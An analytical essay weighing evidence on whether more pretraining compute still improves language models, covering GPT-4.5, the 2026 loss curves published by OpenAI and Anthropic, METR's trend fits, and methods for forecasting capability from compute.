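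GPT-4.5 was certainly expensive to serve. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) lists launch prices per million output tokens of $150 for GPT-4.5, $60 for the reasoning model o1 and $10 for GPT-4o. Generating 10,000 tokens of reasoning would have cost $1.50 at GPT-4.5's price and 60 cents at o1's. OpenAI also had too few chips to offer the model to most subscribers on launch day. In the announcement, OpenAI warned that it might not keep GPT-4.5 available to developers for long, because it had to balance serving current models against building new ones.

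Nesov attributes part of the problem to memory. He estimates that GPT-4.5 might have had about 7 trillion parameters, which take up 7 terabytes at one byte each. The best widely available servers in early 2025 held 1.5 terabytes, so a single copy would have needed five of them working together, and long chains of reasoning would have been impractical. Nvidia's new 72-chip racks hold 13.7 terabytes, enough for the whole model, but they were only starting to arrive in large numbers. In mid-2025 Nesov thought GPT-5 might be a reasoning model of this size. It wasn't, so the public didn't get to see how such a model would perform.

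If Nesov is right, cost was a partly temporary obstacle. Ord is right that buyers care about cost, and a company that ignores serving costs will overestimate the value of a larger training run. But a high price doesn't show that a model has gained little capability.

A company's choice also depends on its alternatives. According to Epoch AI's account of GPT-5, reasoning training on a smaller model was the better use of OpenAI's limited time and chips. That could have been true even if pretraining was working as well as before. Transformer quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as "a big disaster". That would also explain the decision, but the coding comparison depends on how good Anthropic's methods were as well as how much OpenAI's extra compute had achieved.

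How much to infer from the shelving of GPT-4.5 depends on how likely it was if the returns to pretraining had collapsed, and how likely if they were normal. Suppose OpenAI had a 90% chance of shelving the model after a collapse and a 60% chance with normal returns. Someone who initially thought a collapse and normal returns equally likely should then put the probability of a collapse at 60%. These numbers are invented, but the chance of shelving with normal returns can't be very low, given the model's price and the shortage of chips.

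Release decisions also don't reflect all of a model's value. The Epoch AI researcher mentioned earlier suspects that OpenAI used GPT-4.5 to help train o3. If so, outsiders would credit the resulting gains to o3.

### What the comparison can support

METR's time horizon is one measure that covers both the earlier step and the disputed one. OpenAI published METR's estimate of about 30 minutes for GPT-4.5, which came from quick experiments on an unfinished version. The ratios given earlier imply about 5.5 minutes for GPT-4, so the horizon grew roughly 5.5-fold.

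| Step | Increase in compute | Growth in time horizon | Growth per tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 70-fold | 36-fold | 7.0-fold |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, low compute estimate | 6-fold | 5.5-fold | 9-fold |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, Nesov's estimate | 14-fold | 5.5-fold | 4.4-fold |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, high compute estimate | 27-fold | 5.5-fold | 3.3-fold |

The uncertainty about GPT-4.5's compute is enough by itself to change the result from a speed-up to a slowdown. Every row also includes gains from better methods, and neither GPT-4's compute nor its time horizon is known precisely.

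Ord is right that GPT-4.5 was a smaller practical advance than GPT-4 had been, but it was also a smaller step in compute. GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. Even if GPT-4.5 used 14 times as much as GPT-4, that step was only about 60% as large in orders of magnitude. We should therefore expect a smaller advance, and the scores are too confounded to show whether it was smaller than the increase in compute would predict.

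The comparison does count against the claim that pretraining had stopped helping. On SimpleQA, which tests knowledge of obscure facts, GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by 24 points and o1 by 15, and one would expect a larger model trained on more text to know more of these facts. There is also good evidence that pretraining was a poor way to improve coding and mathematics in early 2025, when reasoning training produced larger gains with less compute. Neither finding gives a usable estimate of what a thousandfold increase in compute would do.

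## The training-loss figures OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026

Most of the arguments about GPT-4.5 relied on scores from finished products, which mix the effects of pretraining with those of everything OpenAI did afterwards. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Anthropic responded with its own pretraining loss curve on December 4.

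### OpenAI's series

Pachocki describes a language model as a compressor of text, because the better a model predicts text, the fewer bits it needs to store it. OpenAI measured log-perplexity, another name for the loss, for 13 models on a fixed set of code that it had taken from its own codebase and kept out of training.

Pachocki put GPT-3.5's loss at about 0.99 and GPT-4's at about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other values in this section come from a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), which also gives scores on AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

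| Model | Released | Base-model loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Internal model | Unreleased in November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

A loss of 0.99 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 37%. GPT-4 gives it 40%, and GPT-6.2 Astra gives it 47%.

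Pachocki says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. The link between 0.76 and mathematics was observed only afterwards. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The model at 0.76 also had OpenAI's latest post-training, so its mathematical results can't be credited to pretraining alone.

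GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, which came out two months later. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5, from April 2026, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5. The extra compute in GPT-4.5 therefore seems to have improved its predictions, as OpenAI said at the time. But its loss was only 0.034 lower than GPT-4's, less than half the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

In the series, o3's loss is almost the same as GPT-4o's, so OpenAI probably didn't build o3 on GPT-4.5's base model. OpenAI could still have used GPT-4.5 to write training data for o3.

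### What the measure holds fixed

A base model's loss is fixed before reinforcement learning starts. Neither tools nor longer thinking can lower it, as Pachocki points out. Comparing base models' losses on the same text therefore removes post-training as a confounder.

The figures don't remove the other confounders, because a lower loss can come from more compute, a better algorithm or better data. OpenAI's chart gives each model's date but not its compute, so it shows how fast pretraining improved but not how much of the improvement came from compute. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed the figures and asked for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

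The training data is a particular concern because the test text is code. A developer who adds more code to the training mix will get a lower loss on code, even if the model gets no better at predicting anything else. Raschka mentions the share of code in the mix as one of the unglamorous choices that may bring further gains.

Changes in how models divide text may also distort the series. Mowshowitz raises the concern that OpenAI didn't correct for its switch to a new tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new one has about twice as many distinct tokens, so each token tends to cover more text and is harder to predict. If its tokens were 5% longer on this code, a model that predicted each character as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.956 instead of 0.91. An improvement of 0.046 therefore wouldn't show up, and that is more than the measured gain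 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out set is small. The small size matters less for comparisons between models, because they are all tested on the same text and an unusually hard passage raises all of their losses. The bigger risk is that one company's code may not represent the tasks people care about.

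### METR's two-segment fit

Two days after OpenAI's release, Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, published an analysis for METR. They plotted the losses against release dates and fitted two connected straight lines, leaving the unreleased internal model out of the fit. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year until the lines meet in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

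Other reasonable fits produce different estimates. METR's range for the acceleration is roughly 4-fold to 10-fold, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

Two connected lines have four adjustable numbers: a height, two slopes and the date of the break. That is a lot to estimate from so few models, especially as the second line covers only about nine months. Some of the points may also not be independent. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, probably because they share a base model. In a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic now extend the pretraining of existing models, so successive releases may come from later points in the same training run.

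The slope of the first line depends heavily on whether it includes GPT-3.5. From GPT-4 to o3, the loss fell by 0.008 in 25 months, or 0.004 a year. Starting from GPT-3.5 instead raises the rate to between 0.03 and 0.04 a year, which makes the later acceleration look smaller.

The second slope is just as fragile. If GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.115 between April and November 2026. That would be most of the fall since the break, and it could have come from one jump to a better base model rather than a new, faster trend. Release dates add uncertainty because a model may be released weeks or months after pretraining ends. A fall of 0.117 is 0.156 a year if it took nine months, but 0.117 a year if it took twelve.

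The internal model is 0.032 above the top of Pachocki's next window. OpenAI would cover that distance in two and a half months at the new rate but in about a year and a half at the old rate, so it matters a great deal which description is right. The internal model is some evidence that the fall is continuing, although it appears on the chart earlier than it would have if OpenAI had waited to release it.

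The faster fall is real unless the measurement changed. The drop of 0.115 is more than four times the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3, so ordinary scatter between models can't explain it. The fit doesn't show when the faster fall began or how long it will last.

### How much of the fall compute can explain

Nobody outside OpenAI knows the compute of all 13 models, but the earlier estimates cover three important ones: about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.6 × 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5, and 9.4 × 10²⁶ for GPT-6 Astra. If the estimate for GPT-6 Astra also applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, we can compare how much the loss fell per tenfold increase in compute before and after GPT-4.5.

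| Assumed compute of GPT-4.5 | GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | Fall in loss per tenfold increase | GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra | Fall in loss per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 6-fold | 0.045 | 8-fold | 0.13 |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 14-fold | 0.029 | 3-fold | 0.23 |
| 5.6 × 10²⁶ | 27-fold | 0.024 | 1.7-fold | 0.51 |

Under a scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute should lower the loss by less than the one before. Here the later increase appears to have lowered it 3 to 21 times as much as the earlier one. Even in the most favorable row, compute alone could account for the later fall only if training GPT-6.2 Astra had taken about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than 40 times the estimate.

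So most of the 2026 drop in loss must have another source, unless the measurement changed. Pachocki's wording points to better methods. According to overfeed.news, the post says that "a similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" could come as soon as 2027. The figures don't separate better algorithms from better data, and a larger share of code in the training mix could have contributed.

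GPT-4.5 may have used its compute unusually poorly, which would make the improvement in the step after it look too large. Comparing GPT-4 directly with GPT-6.2 Astra gives a fall in loss of 0.09 per tenfold increase in compute. That figure also includes the effect of more than three and a half years of better methods, so it is probably well above the effect of compute alone.

If each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.024 to 0.045, as the earlier step suggests, a thousandfold increase would lower it by roughly 0.07 to 0.14. OpenAI lowered its loss by about as much between April and November 2026 with perhaps a few times more compute. The estimated effect of compute is somewhat smaller if the comparison starts from GPT-4o, which already had the new tokenizer.

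OpenAI might not have been able to reach 0.761 with GPT-4's compute. If the new methods are scale-dependent improvements, they may have helped only because OpenAI could train such a large model.

### Loss and capability

Techkoll reports that two general measures of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's similar Capability Index, show no break at the time of the 2026 fall in loss.

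The scores in the table above show the same mismatch. From GPT-4o to o3, OpenAI's models gained 22 AECI points in 11 months while the base model's loss fell by 0.002. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, they gained 27 points in 19 months while the loss fell by 0.141. Capability rose more slowly in the period when pretraining improved most. Epoch AI's own scores, which cover the first months of the change, also show no clear speedup. OpenAI's models gained about 10 points a year between o3 and GPT-5.2 and about 13 a year between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, a difference well within the margin of error.

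On December 5, three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation. Base-model loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time. Models also differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens, and the balance between these two abilities has varied over time among OpenAI's models. ECI lets a model write as many tokens as it needs, so getting better at using them can raise scores while the loss hardly changes. METR published this as a research note, which received less review than its reports do, and calls the explanation only a possible one.

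The idea fits the history well. Mowshowitz concludes from the loss chart that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 was "almost entirely in post-training", apart from GPT-4.5. If the gains from reasoning training slowed just as pretraining began to improve faster, overall capability could have kept rising at a steady rate, but no published data shows that this happened.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws, uses the same comparisons to argue that loss misses much of what makes models capable. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on AECI. Large-scale reinforcement learning raised o3's score without changing its base model much.

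GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 make a better pair for estimating the effect of compute, because neither had reasoning training. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher after a 6-fold to 30-fold increase in compute, which is 7 to 13 points per tenfold increase. If that rate held, a thousandfold increase would add 20 to 39 points. These estimates also include the effect of anything else OpenAI improved between the two models. By comparison, o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o with almost no improvement in the base model.

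Open-weight models, which anyone can download, allow a test with more data. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of the base models behind open reasoning models and compared them with ECI. Among models with equal loss, ECI rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov got much the same result measuring loss on code, web pages or a mixture of pretraining text.

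On that estimate, about half of recent progress in open models doesn't appear in the loss. Compute can't account for all of the other half, because better data and algorithms also lower the loss. Ivanov isn't sure that the figure applies to closed models. Open developers can also learn from the outputs of stronger closed models, which would raise their models' scores at a given loss.

### Anthropic's curve

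Anthropic's losses range from 0.313 for its first Claude model to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model when Kaplan wrote. Mythos and Fable are the company's largest models, and Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are progressively smaller.

| Model | Date | Base-model loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
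| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

These numbers are far below OpenAI's, but they don't show whose models are better. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. A difference in units can easily produce a gap this large. If a token averages 3.5 characters, a loss of 0.99 per token equals 0.28 per character. Percentage changes aren't comparable either, because the lowest achievable loss is higher for some kinds of text than for others.

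According to Techkoll, METR's update on Anthropic's figures finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. Part of the difference is that in earlier years OpenAI's loss was nearly flat while Anthropic's kept falling.

The apparent acceleration depends on which models one compares. The loss fell by 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview. It fell slightly more slowly, by 0.017 a year, from Mythos Preview to Opus 5.5, although Opus 5.5 is a smaller model. Ending with the internal model instead gives 0.043 a year, but this exaggerates the speed because it compares an unreleased model with released ones.

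Anthropic's models also improved with little or no change in loss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.5 points higher on AECI than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though their losses are the same to three decimal places. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 with a loss only 0.002 lower. Kaplan adds that some choices, such as how a developer lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, can raise the loss without harming the finished model, so differences of a few thousandths may mean very little.

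AECI, Anthropic's in-house index, needs some care as well, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in publicly available ones. The index also stretches the upper part of the scale compared with Epoch AI's original. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5, AECI rose by 29 points, while Epoch AI's index rose by 19.

### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

After Kaplan's article, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most of "the Claude models we released this year", including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used considerably less. According to backslashN, McCandlish later confirmed that the totals include post-training.

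A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP is only about five times GPT-4's compute and about a ninth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-4.5 probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and it came out a year before any of these models.

"Most" leaves room for exceptions. Nesov reads the statement as compatible with the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more. Anthropic's releases in 2026 include Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and 5.5, and Haiku 5.5. If these six stayed below the limit while Opus 5.5 and three versions of Fable exceeded it, the statement would still be true, and Anthropic's most capable models could still be the ones that used the most compute.

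Even on this narrow reading, the statement is evidence that outside estimates of a secretive developer's compute can be too high by a factor of three or more. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models each took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but now thinks they were smaller and used about half as much hardware as that guess implied.

Epoch AI gives Opus 4.8 an ECI of 158, compared with 129 for a late version of GPT-4o. Nesov puts Opus 4.8 below the limit, so if GPT-4o used between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Opus 4.8 used at most 2 to 10 times as much. At the rate implied by GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, that increase would account for about 4 to 7 of the 29 points, and the rest must have come from other sources.

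Chinese open-weight models are evidence for the same conclusion. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek v4 Pro, from April 2026, took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, less than half of GPT-4's compute. Its ECI is almost identical to GPT-5's. Grok 4 scores slightly lower, though it used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 50 times as much as DeepSeek v4 Pro.

The total for Opus 4.8 may also be incomplete. Nesov thinks the model might have been partly distilled from Mythos 5, which would make it weaker evidence that compute matters little.

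A comparison of Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 might reveal more about scale, since Anthropic released them 12 days apart. Fable 5's ECI is 2.7 points higher. If it used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure Nesov uses for illustration, and Opus 4.8 used 10²⁶, the gain would be under 6 points per tenfold increase in compute, or about 17 for a thousandfold increase. But the error margins on both scores are larger than the gap between them, so the true gain could be zero or several times as large. Any distillation from Mythos would also have narrowed the gap.

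According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks better algorithms account for most of the recent gains, and that pretraining loss is now a far better indicator of a model's ability than training compute. Kaplan also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier in future without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. But Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need large amounts of it. On this view, more chips still help a company make better models, even if its training runs are modest.

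### Compute and research speed at two labs

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate but that Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company attributed the extra gain to more compute and more organizational investment. This attribution carries some weight because the company would know exactly how much compute it used. But compute and investment increased together, and without a figure for either, outsiders can't work out the return to compute.

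METR had unusual access to Anthropic's data when it investigated why the company's progress had accelerated. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought AI's help with research had probably caused much of the speed-up, but cited no decisive evidence.

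Epoch AI's index shows a similar change. Anthropic's best models gained about 10 points a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and about 21 points a year from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5. The change therefore isn't specific to Anthropic's version of the index. The rates would differ somewhat with other starting and ending models.

Moving to a larger model could also explain part of the apparent speedup in research. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a one-time jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fit the data quite well. METR had argued against a jump as the whole explanation, but not against a jump combined with a faster trend.

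Alternatively, Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI. According to a comment on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread by a pseudonymous writer, OpenAI's progress on ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when its first reasoning models appeared, while Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, so the cause may have been the same.

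The loss curve gives some reason to doubt that reinforcement learning was the whole cause. Reinforcement learning would have raised AECI without lowering the loss of Anthropic's base models, but that loss fell from 0.279 in February 2025 to 0.250 in April 2026. Better pretraining must have contributed something, though it is unclear whether the improvement came from size, data or algorithms.

METR may have seen evidence that would help decide between these explanations. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Even people who could read that evidence saw several plausible interpretations of much of it, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain about what it meant.

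## Estimating the effect of compute without relying on one comparison

Researchers can estimate the effect of compute by training a series of models for the purpose or by comparing hundreds of released models at once, rather than relying on comparisons between a few released models.

### Training ladders

A training ladder is a series of models that a developer trains with one recipe at increasing compute to predict how a larger model will perform. Because the methods stay the same, the slope of the curve through the models' results measures the return to compute for that recipe.

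The best-known example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained small models with the same methods as GPT-4, each using at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted the usual scaling law, with a floor on loss, to their results. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. OpenAI made the prediction soon after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results from that run.

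OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It fitted

−(average of log pass rate) = a·C^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, *C* is training compute, and *a* and *k* are fitted numbers. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the formula can't handle a problem that the small models never solve. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. It published the chart for one group, and reported that its forecasts for the others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

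The loss forecast extrapolated across more than a thousandfold increase in compute. It is the best public evidence that a developer can extrapolate loss that far, but it is a single success that OpenAI chose to publish, and nobody outside the company knows how many similar forecasts failed.

OpenAI described one task on which extrapolation would have failed. In "hindsight neglect", a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible when someone made it, regardless of how it turned out. Among OpenAI's earlier models, the larger ones did worse, but GPT-4 got nearly every question right.

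Outsiders can't repeat the exercise. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Its charts show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, the code it tested the models on is private, and it never released the small models. A reader can estimate the loss curve from the chart and extend it, but can't fit other curves to the same data or find out how a given loss relates to performance on other tasks.

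### Whether benchmark scores are predictable

Researchers disagree about whether ladders can predict benchmark scores, not just loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data on how task performance changes as loss falls. It found that performance followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend.

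Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, came to a more optimistic conclusion. They ran 130 training experiments at Apple with one modern recipe and fitted a curve directly from compute to accuracy:

−log Q = A / C^α

*Q* is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 1. Each benchmark has its own fitted values of *A* and *α*. Accuracy follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

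Krajewski and colleagues fitted the curve to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, then predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. The predictions were off by an average of 2 percentage points across 12 benchmarks. The largest error was 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K. The common alternative is to predict a measure such as loss from compute, and then accuracy from that measure. Its errors were about three times as large, which the team attributes to mistakes in the first step carrying over into the second.

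The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Lourie's team studied many kinds of tasks and experimental setups, including tasks on which the models showed no clear improvement. The Apple team used popular benchmarks and a single recipe, and when fitting this formula it excluded any model that scored less than 5 points above guessing. It also predicted less than one order of magnitude ahead. Benchmark scores can be quite predictable under those conditions even if they are unpredictable in general.

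One of the Apple experiments supports this reading. The main dataset was 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics. When the researchers trained a second series of models on web text alone and changed nothing else, scores on general knowledge still rose smoothly with compute, but scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance. Someone who had only the second series would have concluded that more compute does not improve programming.

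### Hiding the largest model

A forecaster can test a curve by leaving out the largest model, fitting the curve to the others, and checking how well it predicts the largest model's performance. The forecaster can then leave out more and more of the larger models to measure how far ahead the predictions remain useful.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, did this with Pythia, a public family of eight model sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They chose it because its developers had saved many checkpoints and disclosed how much text each had been trained on. They tried to predict how the 12-billion-parameter model would perform on 128 problems from GSM8K after training on 300 billion tokens, or about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP.

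Forecasts from compute were reliable only if the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target, or about one and a half when each model had 10,000 attempts per problem. When the fit included only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted exponents became unstable. Forecasting the effect of a thousandfold increase in compute means extrapolating three orders of magnitude, which is beyond the range that worked here.

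Even the reliable forecasts were rough. For one attempt per problem, the typical error was about 10% of the negative logarithm of the success rate. If the true success rate is 2%, the negative logarithm is 3.9, and a 10% error in it gives a forecast of either 1.4% or 3.0%.

The number of attempts also changed the fitted curve. With one attempt, the fitted floor was about 2, which implies that no amount of compute would raise the success rate above e^(−2), or 14%. With 100 attempts, the floor almost vanished. The apparent 14% limit is probably due more to fitting a curve to models that rarely solve anything than to a limit of the recipe.

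Schaeffer and colleagues found a steadier relationship between a model's success rate and the probability it assigns to a correct worked solution. The fitted numbers barely changed even when the researchers used only models with about 100,000 times less compute than the target model. However, the formula requires the target model's probability as an input, so a developer using it before training that model would first have to predict the probability from compute. Any error in that prediction would carry over to the estimated success rate.

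These tests covered one small model family and mostly one benchmark, so the limit of two orders of magnitude isn't a general law. OpenAI predicted loss across four orders of magnitude. But the result is a good reason to distrust any benchmark forecast three orders of magnitude ahead if its method hasn't passed a test at a similar distance.

### Pooling model families

Most outsiders can't afford to train a ladder, but they can use the scores of models that others have already trained. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) set out a way to do this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. It works in four steps:

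1. Collect the scores of about 100 public models on a set of standard benchmarks.
2. Use principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. Three combinations accounted for about 97% of the variation. These are the capability factors.
3. Within each model family, fit each factor as a straight line in the logarithm of training compute. Every family gets its own slope and height.
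4. Fit an S-shaped curve from the factors to a task of interest, such as operating software as an agent.

We can then compare families by how much compute a reference family would need to match each model's score. Suppose the main factor rises by 2 units in the reference family with every tenfold increase in compute. If a model from another family scores 1 unit above a reference model trained with the same compute, the reference family would need half an order of magnitude more compute, or about 3.2 times as much, to match it.

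Ruan's team used the method to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on simpler tests, with a curve fitted to weaker models. The result is useful for choosing or evaluating a model, but it did not test what more compute does, because the prediction started from GPT-4's own scores. Only the third step involves compute, and it relies on the few model sizes each developer released.

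Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, criticize the approach for having too many separate coefficients, which they say leads to a poor fit and weak predictions. Their own model has fewer. Each family gets a level for each underlying skill, and the return to model size and training text is the same for all families:

skill = family level + β × (size and amount of text)

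expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(λ × skill + b)))

Here *g* is the score from guessing, *λ* is how strongly the benchmark depends on the skill, and *b* is how easy the benchmark is. With several skills, the model adds up their contributions. The family levels are the latent variables, which the method has to infer from scores because nobody can observe them directly.

Suppose a four-option test has *g* = 0.25, an AI model's exponent is currently 0, and a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.8 to λ × skill. The AI model scores 62.5% now and would score 94% with a thousand times the compute. If a better family's level also adds 0.8, the statistical model assumes that switching to that family has the same effect as using ten times as much compute, whether the models are small or large.

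Sharing the slope makes the estimates more stable, because the estimate for a family with only two or three sizes also uses data from the other families. But it assumes that no improvement's benefit depends on scale, and there is considerable evidence that some do. If families have different slopes, the shared slope is an average that may not apply to the recipe a developer wants to scale up.

Cai and colleagues applied the model to hundreds of language models and 12 benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. They found that different skills grow with scale in different ways, so a single overall curve describes the data less well. The method can also give a prediction interval for an untested model. Its statistical guarantees depend on having many families, and adding more sizes to a few families isn't enough. The guarantees also depend on the families being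 independent, which distillation makes doubtful.

Neither method removes confounders within a family, such as better data or post-training for its larger models.

### The best score at each level of compute

Zhang and colleagues, in the study of about 7,000 model checkpoints discussed earlier, estimate the score that a good developer can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. They call this approach prescriptive scaling. An average curve is less suitable for this because many models with the same pretraining compute score badly due to poor post-training, so the average depends partly on how many weak models people have uploaded.

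For each benchmark, the researchers fit an S-shaped curve below which 98% of models should fall at any given level of compute:

attainable score = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + b·z)))

where *z* is the logarithm of pretraining compute, *y₀* is the lowest level of the curve, *L* is its height, and *a* and *b* set its position and steepness. The fitting procedure penalizes a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below, which pushes the curve up to the 98% level.

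The estimate does not use the single best score, because that score may come from a fluke or from training on the test. For example, one model built on Llama 3.2-1B scored 83% on a set of reasoning tasks called BBH, while the next-best model with the same base scored 36%. The top model's name began with "Benchmaxx", which suggests it was trained to score well on benchmarks.

At 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimated attainable scores were 54% on MATH Level 5, 56% on MMLU-Pro and 83% on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions. The researchers tested such estimates by dividing the leaderboard's models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitting curves to each period and checking them on the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%.

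That is less impressive than it sounds, because a curve that is much too high would cover 100% of models and miss the target by only 2 points. The researchers also measured error with the fitting penalty, which increases when a curve is too high. By that measure, the S-shaped curve did 21% better on later models than a flat line that ignores compute, so knowing a model's compute helped, but only moderately.

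The test also excluded later models whose compute fell outside the range of the earlier ones. It shows that the relationship between compute and attainable scores was fairly stable over time, but not whether that relationship would hold with a thousand times more compute.

Mathematics was the main exception. Later models kept exceeding the curve on MATH Level 5, mostly models trained with a lot of compute. In a separate fit by model size, the attainable score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The newer models may have trained on more text, so they did not necessarily use the same amount of compute as older models of that size.

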